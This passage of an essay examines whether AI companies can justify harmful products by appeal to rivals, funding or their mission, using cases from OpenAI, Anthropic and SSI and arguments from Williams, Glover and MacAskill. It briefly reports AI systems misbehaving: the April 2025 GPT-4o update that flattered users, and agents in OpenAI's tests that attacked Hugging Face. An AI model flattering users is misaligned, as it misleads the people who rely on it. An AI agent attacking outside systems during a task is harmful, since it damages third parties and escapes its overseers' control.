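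| Situation | *h* | *r* | *k* | Injuries avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few customers move to an equally harmful rival | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 7 |
| Nearly all move to an equally harmful rival | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Nearly all move to a safer rival | 10 | 0.9 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Most move to a rival that is twice as harmful | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | −6 |

In the last case, withdrawing causes six extra injuries. This can happen only if the rival's product is more harmful than the company's own. A company that is no safer than its rivals can argue that withdrawing would achieve little, but not that it would make things worse. To argue that it would make things worse, a company must be safer with respect to the harm in question. Strict safeguards against biological weapons don't support this argument if the company's chatbot handles a suicidal teenager as badly as its rivals' chatbots do.

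The share who would move, *r*, depends on what customers want. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI companies are under pressure to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. Most programmers and hackers who lost access to Claude Code would probably switch to another tool. Hackers who switched to a downloaded model would be harder to monitor, so *k* could be higher for them. But ChatGPT kept growing after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025, so there is no sign that many users left to find a more flattering chatbot. Replaceability is therefore a weak defense of a harmful feature if few customers would switch to get it.

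The answer also changes over time. Chips are scarce, so rivals could not serve all of Anthropic's customers next week, but within a year or two they could take over its data centers. Rivals that took on Anthropic's customers might also have to turn away some of their own. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, describes a similar chain in the job market, where the person who takes your place leaves another job for someone else to fill. Comparing yourself only with your direct replacement leaves out these later effects.

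The formula leaves out the product's benefits, which customers who don't move to a rival would lose. It also leaves out the effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Suppose the company has 100 million customers, and the last row of the table applies. Withdrawing would then cause 600 extra injuries a year. But suppose also that the company's presence brings dangerous AI forward by one month, and that losing a month of preparation raises the chance of human extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that month costs

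0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000

lives in expectation. If an injury and a death count equally, for simplicity, withdrawing now avoids

−600 + 80,000 = 79,400

casualties. A single month is enough to reverse the answer. The effect could also go the other way if the company persuades its rivals to slow down, and any catastrophe that its safety research prevents counts in favor of staying. For anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously, the effect on speed therefore matters far more than where the customers go.

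### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic decided in the summer of 2022 not to release its first version of Claude, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for Time. Amodei feared that a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March.

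Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected holding back was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". According to NDTV, he said in a podcast interview in early 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months", and that the wait was very expensive and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

Supporters see the decision as evidence of good faith because Anthropic gave up so much by making it. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that contrasted Anthropic's delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. One participant in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, credited Anthropic with passing up investment and hype it could easily have had.

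Another participant doubted that the delay had slowed anyone down. They thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Reuters later reported something similar in a June 2026 article that Inside Retail reprinted. OpenAI had been considering a launch in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. But in mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. They shipped ChatGPT about two weeks later.

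Both readings can be right, because they compare what happened with different alternatives. If Anthropic had released Claude in the late summer of 2022, the race would probably have started about three months earlier. If Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023, more than three months later than it did. So holding Claude back may have delayed the race by a few months, but building it may have brought it forward by about as much. These estimates are rough. OpenAI could have missed its March date or rushed for some other reason, and launching a chatbot three months earlier doesn't necessarily bring dangerous AI forward by three months.

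An early launch can also have good effects. Perrigo notes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years. The Reuters account weakens the case for building frontier models and keeping them private, because rivals may respond to a model they have only heard about.

### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race?

Some critics in the AI safety movement make a larger charge, which starts before Anthropic existed. In 2019 several of its future founders, then at OpenAI, developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as its size, data and computing power increase. Anthropic says that the same team led the work on GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model, and that the scaling results were one reason for training it.

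These critics argue that the founders showed every other company what to build. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but Google did not treat chatbots as an emergency until ChatGPT came out. The critics say that nobody else was ready to train such large models on so much text, and that the founders made powerful AI arrive years sooner. The founders then started a second company to compete with the first, though they may have told early supporters that they would not push the frontier.

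Much of this work began as an effort to make AI safer. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, says that scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback all started as safety projects at OpenAI and later brought it commercial success. Hao describes Amodei's approach as speeding up AI's development while restraining its adoption. That could leave time to make a model safe before many people use it, but it requires control over when models are released, and Amodei did not run OpenAI.

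The opposing view is that rivals would have reached the same point anyway. Anthropic says the computing power used for the largest models was already growing tenfold each year before its founders worked out the scaling laws. Google demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021. Amodei says a couple of other companies could also see in 2022 how powerful these models were. Some defenders add that if everyone worried about AI had refused to work at the frontier, only less worried people would have worked there.

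This evidence makes it likely that large language models would have appeared without Anthropic's founders, but it doesn't show that they would have appeared as soon. Google had capable models and did not rush to sell them, so another company's ability to build a chatbot is weak evidence that it would have started a race. The founders' results also helped persuade their own team to train GPT-3, so the founders can't easily claim that those results had no effect on others. They therefore probably sped up development, but the critics' estimate of several years is a guess.

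The acceleration also brought more money for safety. Hao reports that funding for AI safety research from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, from an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. Funding rose partly because the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 convinced people that the danger was more urgent. The extra money partly offsets the lost time, though spending on capabilities also grew.

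#### Jaan Tallinn's replies

Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, replied online to some of these critics that they usually implied, wrongly, that AI would have happened much more slowly without his investment. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He added that his donations grow with his wealth and are needed most if AI advances quickly.

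Tallinn was probably right that others would have supplied the money. But this shows only that he was replaceable as an investor, not that Anthropic was replaceable as a company, and the critics mainly object to what Anthropic's founders did.

An investor's approval may also be harder to replace than the money. Tallinn wasn't sure, but he thought it plausible that safety-minded investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He said he had hesitated because investing might signal approval, and had discussed the decision with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent critic of the AI companies. He still didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He also acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether safety spending makes up for faster development, or even whether an action does more good than harm.

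### Does "someone else would" excuse a wrong?

Even if a company is right that its rivals would do the same harm, it may still be doing something wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised this problem in 1973 with a story that God and the Good Life's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the work will go on without him, and that the person who gets the job instead will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

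Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, would normally tell George to accept, because his family would benefit and the research would go more slowly. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams objects that this ignores the idea that each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and someone else develops the weapons, George may have missed a chance to slow the work, but he has not developed any weapons himself.

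Williams's other example is Jim, a traveler who comes upon a captain about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams points out that if Jim refused and the captain said this left him no alternative, the captain would be lying, since he could still let everyone go. The same reply applies to AI companies that blame their conduct on competition, because each of them chose to enter the race and can choose to leave it. But Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, so he did not think personal responsibility always outweighs the consequences.

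#### Glover on making no difference

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considers the excuse that someone else would do the same harm anyway. He starts with a scientist who uses it to justify working on chemical and biological weapons, and with Britain's use of it to justify selling arms to South Africa under apartheid. He observes that if the excuse worked in these cases, it would be hard to find any wrong it could not justify, because someone will always be willing to work as a hit man or a torturer.

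Unlike Williams, Glover thinks consequences decide the matter. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, explains that, for him, an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But Glover thinks people are often too quick to assume their actions make no difference. A scientist who refuses weapons work on principle can do more useful research instead, make weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job secretly hoping to slow the work has to keep deceiving people, and the deception may spread to the rest of their life.

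Glover admits that these side effects will not always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more good by accepting the job. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell matters much more. A leading AI company is closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist, because governments, investors and rivals all notice what it does. If Anthropic stopped developing frontier AI and explained why, the announcement might do more to slow AI than the loss of its products, though people might also soon forget it.

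#### MacAskill on taking the job

MacAskill goes furthest in defending controversial work. He argues that it is often better to take a well-paid but morally controversial job and donate the earnings than to take an innocuous job that pays less. He also gives a rough calculation for well-paid jobs that are innocuous. A typical graduate in one could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as effective as the one where the graduate would have worked. Half the good from the graduate's own charity job would have happened anyway, so the donor does

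2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40

times as much good. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary, and MacAskill himself presents them as a guess. The funding argument for AI companies has the same structure, with safety research in place of charity.

MacAskill recognizes that harm complicates this. His easiest case is an engineer at a petrochemical company. Carbon dioxide harms everyone a little, so if the engineer's replacement would have produced as much of it, nobody is worse off because the engineer took the job. A trader who speculates on wheat is a harder case. Another trader would have made different trades and hurt different people, so some people are worse off because this trader took the job. MacAskill still thinks the job can be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and the trader either does less harm than a replacement would or produces a much greater good.

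Selling chatbots is more like trading wheat. If OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT, other chatbots would have injured some people, but mostly different people. So an AI company can't use the engineer's defense that nobody is worse off.

MacAskill's argument also assumes that the job exists whether or not you take it. But Anthropic's founders created a new competitor, which added to the number of frontier companies. In the same paper, MacAskill defends his view with the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler is admirable partly because he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. Holding Claude back in 2022 was somewhat similar, but in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public at the time.

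#### What the excuse can and can't do

In a competitive market, another seller is nearly always available, so if "someone else would" excused every sale, a company could do almost nothing wrong. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* makes this objection to the excuse in arms dealing. Most of the people who tortured for repressive governments were also replaceable, and that did not make torture permissible.

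Replaceability helps show how much better off the world would be if the company withdrew, but it doesn't settle who has wronged whom. Suppose a company skips a safety test and its chatbot injures Ana. If the company had withdrawn, a rival's chatbot would have injured Ben. The total harm is the same either way, but Ana still has a complaint against the company that skipped the test, and the company can't answer it by pointing to the rival's carelessness.

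The best reply is that nobody knows in advance whether they will be Ana or Ben. If a careful company injures five people per million customers where a rival would injure ten, every customer is safer with the careful company in the market and would want it to stay. This is a good reason to want the company to sell its product, but not a reason to accept injuries it could have prevented with reasonable care. Customers would also want it to run the test.

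### When every company gives the same excuse

So far the excuse has come from one company at a time. Now suppose three companies each have a million customers, and each product causes ten serious injuries a year. If one company withdrew, 90% of its customers would move to the other two, so it would prevent only

10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1

injury. All three can truthfully say this. The injuries they admit they could prevent add up to three, but their products injure 30 people. If all three withdrew together and their customers had nowhere else to go, they would prevent all 30. Even if 40% of the customers moved to equally harmful products from other suppliers, they would still prevent

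30 − 0.4 × 30 = 18.

Each company's excuse is true only because the others keep selling, and the others can use the same excuse, so nobody seems responsible for most of the harm. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog replying to MacAskill, people who earn money in finance and donate it can take comfort in feeling wholly responsible for the good they do while sharing responsibility for the harm with everyone else in the industry.

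Glover imagines 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's plate of beans. A week later they return, and each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers have still lost their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Similarly, if ten companies together bring dangerous AI forward by ten months, each could be responsible for about one month, even if nobody could detect the effect of one company leaving.

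A common response to this excuse is to ask what would happen if everyone acted this way. Glover doesn't think this question helps much. If we ignore what others will do, we can reach dangerous conclusions, such as that one country should disarm while its enemies keep their weapons. If we take their behavior into account, we get the same answer as when we ask about our own action alone. This reasoning supports a company that refuses to stop while its rivals continue, but gives less support to one that refuses even if they would stop too.

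Tallinn called a version of this criticism, aimed at his own investment, fair from the perspective of functional decision theory. Under this theory, roughly, you should choose as if you were choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. If many investors and founders reason that someone else would build AI anyway, each of them helps to make it true. The computer engineer Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubted that the theory applies well to people, because their reasoning differs too much. But the leading AI companies state their reasons publicly and watch each other closely, so their decisions are probably more linked than those of most strangers.

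Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry to remove the dilemma. Anyone who relies on the excuse should share that aim. If competition is all that keeps a company from stopping, it should be willing to say publicly what its rivals would have to do for it to stop, and how each side could check that the other had complied. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the leading developers to slow down together was a step in this direction. A company that makes such an offer and is turned down can argue much more credibly that its rivals leave it little choice than a company that has never made one.

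## Could the same money and standing be had with less harm?

Even if a good enough end justifies some harm, it does so only when no less harmful way to reach that end is available. A company has to pass this necessity test separately for each product, because needing revenue does not mean needing every source of it. OpenAI dropped its video app and its plans for erotic content in March 2026 and kept raising money, which is good evidence that it needed neither. Advertising in ChatGPT and Anthropic's search for money in the Gulf are harder to judge.

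### What the test compares

Suppose a chatbot brings in $1 billion a year and seriously injures 100 people. A version with stronger safeguards would bring in $950 million and injure 20. The company might defend the first version by weighing $1 billion against 100 injuries. But it could have had most of that money anyway, so the necessity test compares only the differences: $50 million and 80 injuries. If about 2% of revenue pays for safety compute, as it roughly does at Anthropic, the riskier version buys

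0.02 × $50,000,000 = $1,000,000

of safety compute a year, at the cost of 80 serious injuries.

A workable version of the test lets a company stop adding safeguards when the next one would hurt its mission and its users more than it would help the people it protects. Without that limit, the test would forbid almost everything, because a company can nearly always make a product slightly safer by spending more or selling less. Carmakers, for example, could save lives by limiting every car to 30 miles an hour. Reasonable people will disagree about when a company has done enough. The company also has to be judged on what it could have known at the time, since an alternative that looks obvious in hindsight may have looked hopeless when it made the decision.

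### Sora

OpenAI released Sora, a social app for sharing short AI-generated videos, in September 2025. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes it as an attempt to win attention, and possibly advertising money, from TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. The app worried Hollywood and raised concerns about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people.

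In October, Altman answered critics on X who contrasted the app with his talk of needing trillions of dollars for AI that could help treat cancer. He wrote that OpenAI did "mostly need the capital" for AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort went to AGI. He added that it was also "nice to show people cool new tech", according to Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment*. This is the same funding argument, applied to scientific discovery instead of safety.

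Sora seems to have earned very little. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch* puts its lifetime in-app sales at about $2.1 million, roughly 1/6,000 of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The app also used scarce chips. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI employees had complained about Sora's drag on the company's computing resources. Parekh adds that OpenAI had just raised another $10 billion, bringing its latest fundraising to more than $120 billion.

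OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would close Sora. The app's last day would be April 26, and the interface that let other companies use the model would close on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. A planned $1 billion investment from Disney also collapsed. But a spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) that the Sora research team would continue its work on simulating the world, now to advance robotics. That research probably never depended on the app if it can continue without it.

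OpenAI could not have known in September 2025 that the app would earn so little, and Disney's interest suggests the bet was not foolish. But it could have done less harm from the start by selling the model to film studios and other businesses, without a public feed and with tight limits on showing real people. Closing the app later did not undo the damage. Civil society critics objected that the people affected still had no redress for the app's "reverberating" harms, according to a summary of Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*.

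### Erotic content

Altman also announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). That defense rests on adults' freedom to choose, so it would be just as good or bad for a company with no mission.

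The launch slipped from December 2025 to early 2026. In March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* reports that a spokesperson cited unresolved safety and compliance concerns, including the need to keep explicit material away from minors. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also said it was refocusing on other products, the same reason it had given for closing Sora.

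The investors' objections weaken any claim that the feature was necessary for OpenAI's mission. OpenAI gets most of its funding from investors, and some of them evidently thought erotica would do the company more harm than good.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on February 9, 2026, the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she warned that OpenAI risked repeating Facebook's mistakes (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*).

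Hitzig does not think advertising is wrong in itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) explains that she accepts that models are expensive to run and that ads bring in revenue. Her concern is what people have told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs. She calls this an unprecedented "archive of human candor", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Advertisers could use this archive to manipulate people. Hitzig does not trust OpenAI to keep its promises about ads once it depends on the income.

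Altman had called advertising a "last resort" about two years earlier, according to Tangermann, in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. He now defends it as a way to bring AI to people who can't afford a subscription. The necessity case is much stronger here than for Sora, because ads could bring in serious money. If they earned $5 a year from each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the total would be

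$5 × 900,000,000 = $4,500,000,000,

or about a third of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. Charging everyone for ChatGPT instead would shut out many of the people who have the fewest alternatives.

But OpenAI has options besides running ads or excluding people who can't pay. It could charge businesses more and use the money to pay for free accounts. It could also choose ads based only on a user's latest question, not their history, or let an outside body with real power check how it uses the data. Each option would cost some revenue. Hitzig describes the task as designing a structure that neither excludes people nor manipulates them.

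Hitzig's argument about incentives is also plausible given that OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users in April 2025, when returning users mainly helped the company impress investors. With ads, each extra hour someone spends talking to ChatGPT can earn money directly. The harm Hitzig predicts may never occur, but a company that waits for proof of it will by then find the income harder to give up. OpenAI kept advertising when it cut other projects in March.

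### Anthropic and Gulf money

On July 20, 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message, which leaked to Wired, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). He acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle "to run a business on".

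The American Bazaar recalled that Anthropic had earlier declined Saudi money. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI entered the world, partly so that authoritarian states could not overpower them.

Almost nobody holds the principle that Amodei rejected. Any large company sells to some bad people, and a critic of the Gulf investment can accept that. The critic's narrower complaint is that Anthropic planned to strengthen the kind of government Amodei had warned about, and perhaps to give it some influence over a frontier company. To pass the necessity test on this complaint, Anthropic would have to show that it could not raise enough money elsewhere.

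Amodei's claim was weaker than that, because "substantially harder" means that the company could have stayed at the frontier without the money, but at greater expense or risk. Later events suggest that other investors were willing to put in a great deal. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion round in February 2026, according to Dubach, and the public offering and private placement in November raised more than $107 billion. Amodei could not have counted on either in July 2025, and some of the later money may have come from the Gulf. Still, a company that expected such sums could have tried harder to raise money elsewhere first, or accepted only small stakes with no influence.

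Safety research at Anthropic costs far less than $100 billion. Amodei wanted the money in order to keep Anthropic at the frontier, so only the positioning argument could justify taking it.

### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic has also sold Claude to American military and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Selling with such limits is an option between refusing military work and accepting whatever the customer wants.

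Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and in March 2026 Amodei confirmed that the department had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier out of military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). Three weeks later a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But in September an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

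The contract's full value of $200 million was about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation put more at stake, because other firms that sell to the military might stop using Claude. Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, and investors bought its shares in November while the appeals ruling was in force.

It is less clear how much harm the refusal prevented. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, OpenAI made its own agreement with the department, allowing its technology to be used for "all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight protocols. So the government had another supplier. But Anthropic at least did not take part in uses it considered wrong, and it showed that a frontier company could turn down a powerful customer and keep growing. That makes it harder for any company in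 a similar position to say it can't afford to lose a much smaller sum by fixing a harmful feature.

### Other ways to stay in business

AI companies have at least six less harmful alternatives to selling new models to everyone as soon as they can:

| Route | Main cost | Harm it would spare | Companies' reason for not taking it, or not going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell only to businesses | Fewer users and less public influence | Much of the harm to teenagers and people in crisis | OpenAI wants capable AI in as many hands as possible |
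| Release models more slowly | Delayed sales, and customers lost to rivals | Failures that longer testing would catch | Rivals may not wait |
| Check ages and strengthen safeguards | Less privacy, and adults wrongly restricted | Some harm to minors and people in crisis | Adults should be free to choose |
| Keep models for internal use | All direct revenue from those models | Harm to customers, and misuse by them | Anthropic says keeping a model internal does not make it safe |
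| Have no product | All revenue and most influence | All harm from products | OpenAI says investors would not give it enough money without one |
| Use public or charitable money | Smaller budgets and dependence on the funder | Pressure to sell harmful products | Donations fell far short of OpenAI's plans |

#### Business customers

Anthropic is the best evidence that a company can reach the frontier without a mass consumer audience. It sells mainly to businesses and programmers, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was higher than OpenAI's in all of 2025. OpenAI has moved the same way. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) calls the end of Sora the biggest sign yet of the company's shift toward a more practical, business-focused strategy.

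A company that sold only to businesses would have far fewer users like Adam Raine. Hackers could still do harm with its products, because they use the same programming tools as honest customers. Some harm would also move from users to workers. Dubach reports that the insurer AIG sped up its underwriting eight to ten times in a pilot of Claude, which is good for AIG, but some underwriters could lose their jobs. Ordinary people would also lose the benefits of free chatbots, so OpenAI's reason for serving them is serious.

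#### Slower release

Anthropic's results allow a rough estimate of what a delay costs. Revenue grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, or about 13.6% a month. If all of that growth had come one month later, third-quarter revenue would have been

$17.0 billion ÷ 1.136 ≈ $15.0 billion,

a loss of about $2 billion, or 12%. The true loss would probably be smaller, because a company goes on selling its older models in the meantime, and Anthropic has said that demand for compute exceeded what it could supply.

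Government restrictions in mid-2026 gave a rough test of whether AI companies can delay a release without losing their standing. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had Anthropic restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over concerns about their hacking abilities, and that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Anthropic's models were unavailable from June 12 to July 1, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on July 9. Neither company lost its place at the frontier. But the government had restricted both at about the same time, and a company that waited alone would run a greater risk of falling behind. OpenAI took that risk in September when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behavior.

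Slower release is therefore expensive, but companies can afford a delay of weeks or a few months. OpenAI allegedly compressed testing of about that length into one week before launching GPT-4o.

#### Age checks and safeguards

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced age prediction worldwide to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. Particle.news reports that adults have complained of being misclassified as minors. They can correct the mistake by verifying their age through an outside company.

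ChatGPT has so many users that even an accurate system makes many such mistakes. If 800 million of its weekly users are adults and the system misjudges 1% of them, it wrongly restricts 8 million people. Most would only be inconvenienced, though some may not want to prove their age to a company that already holds their private conversations. Missing a minor can be much worse. Mathias Habib died at 15, three months after age prediction began. An age check also does nothing for adults in crisis, so ChatGPT would still need safeguards that keep working in long conversations.

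This route costs little compared with the others and leaves most of the business intact, so a company that has not taken it has the weakest claim that its mission made the harm unavoidable.

#### Internal use

A company could use its best models for research and sell only older ones, an option that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November 2026. This would protect customers from harm by the best models, and criminals without access to those models could not misuse them. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in OpenAI's own tests. It would also give the company's staff abilities that nobody else had, and leave the public knowing less about what AI could do. The company would lose more income as rivals released better models.

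#### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company plans to build one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and promised not to release anything before it. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists its funding:

| Date | Amount raised | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|
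| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

SSI employs about 50 people. According to NVIDIA (2026), the latest deal will increase SSI's compute about tenfold. As of November 14, 2026, the company had released no model, product or paper, and FutureSearch (2026) gave it a 5% chance of showing the public anything before the end of the year.

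Sutskever defended the strategy in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that larger companies spent much of their money serving customers and also needed engineers, salespeople and research on new features for their products, so SSI's budget for pure research was closer to theirs than it appeared from the headline figures. Patel replied that OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised by then. Sutskever answered that rivals spread this money over many projects, and that researchers had developed some of the field's most important ideas with very little compute. He gave the example of the original 2017 transformer paper, in which no experiment used more than 64 chips.

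At Anthropic's estimated rate of about $240 million a quarter, SSI's $8 billion would pay for safety compute for about eight years. But it would last just over four months at the rate Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, which was $5.56 billion for the quarter. SSI's funding is therefore evidence against the claim that only sales can pay for safety research, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a company needs sales to stay at the frontier.

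Few others could copy SSI, because investors were backing a founder with an exceptional record. They also knew from ChatGPT and Claude how much money a successful model could make, so SSI benefits from products that other companies sell. Its investors may also not wait indefinitely. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that some are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product.

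SSI has no product that could harm users, but it has also published no safety research that others could use, and outsiders can't check whether its methods work. Sutskever told Patel that staying out of the market protects a company from a "rat race" and its difficult trade-offs. But he had come to put more weight on releasing AI step by step, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. Patel added that airplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them and fixed the failures. Sutskever expected SSI to release its system gradually in any case.

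#### Public and charitable money

Anthropic's safety compute costs roughly $1 billion a year, about as much as European governments spend on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. A group of rich countries could easily afford the same for AI safety, but matching Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion would be harder, so publicly funded researchers would still need access to companies' models.

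Public money would remove the need to please customers, but the funder would have its own demands. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department partly because almost all of its income came from elsewhere. A laboratory that depended on one government for its whole budget would have found it much harder to refuse.

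## Are the people harmed being treated as the price of safety?

Suppose a company needs the revenue from a harmful product and has no less harmful way to get it. Whether it may sell the product then depends on how to weigh the people the product hurts against the people the company might save. Anyone who simply adds up lives will accept almost any product, as long as they think the company makes extinction slightly less likely. Many philosophers reject this reasoning, but they don't condemn every harmful product either. Their objection is strongest when a company profits from the very thing that hurts someone, which is the case for only some of the people AI companies harm.

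### Eight lives for one

With eight billion people alive, a company that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion saves

0.000000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8

lives in expectation. A product that pays for this reduction and costs one life saves seven lives on balance, so it passes.

People can make this argument in good faith. The eight matter as much as the one, and they are easy to overlook only because nobody will ever learn their names. Governments reason similarly when they decide which medicines to buy. The case gets stronger if future generations count. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, cites a very conservative estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 100 trillion people are still to come, in expectation. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 of them.

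If the company instead raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion, for example by making its rivals hurry, the expected number of deaths is nine, eight from the added risk of extinction plus the person the product kills.

Small changes in confidence matter just as much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 51% chance that a company lowers the risk by one in a million, and a 49% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected saving is

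(0.51 − 0.49) × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 160

lives, so a product that kills 100 people passes. Swap the two percentages, and the company costs 160 lives before anyone counts the product's victims. Nobody can tell 51% from 49% on a question like this. The history of Anthropic's founding, for instance, leaves it unclear whether the company has made AI safer or mainly made it arrive sooner. Someone who already trusts the company will get a number that permits nearly anything, and someone who distrusts it will get a number that permits nothing.

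### Who gains and who loses

Some philosophers think it would be wrong to add up harms and benefits across people even if the numbers were right. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. When one person suffers so that others benefit, the person who suffers doesn't get the benefit. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that there are only separate people, each with one life, and no larger being who experiences the total. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons.

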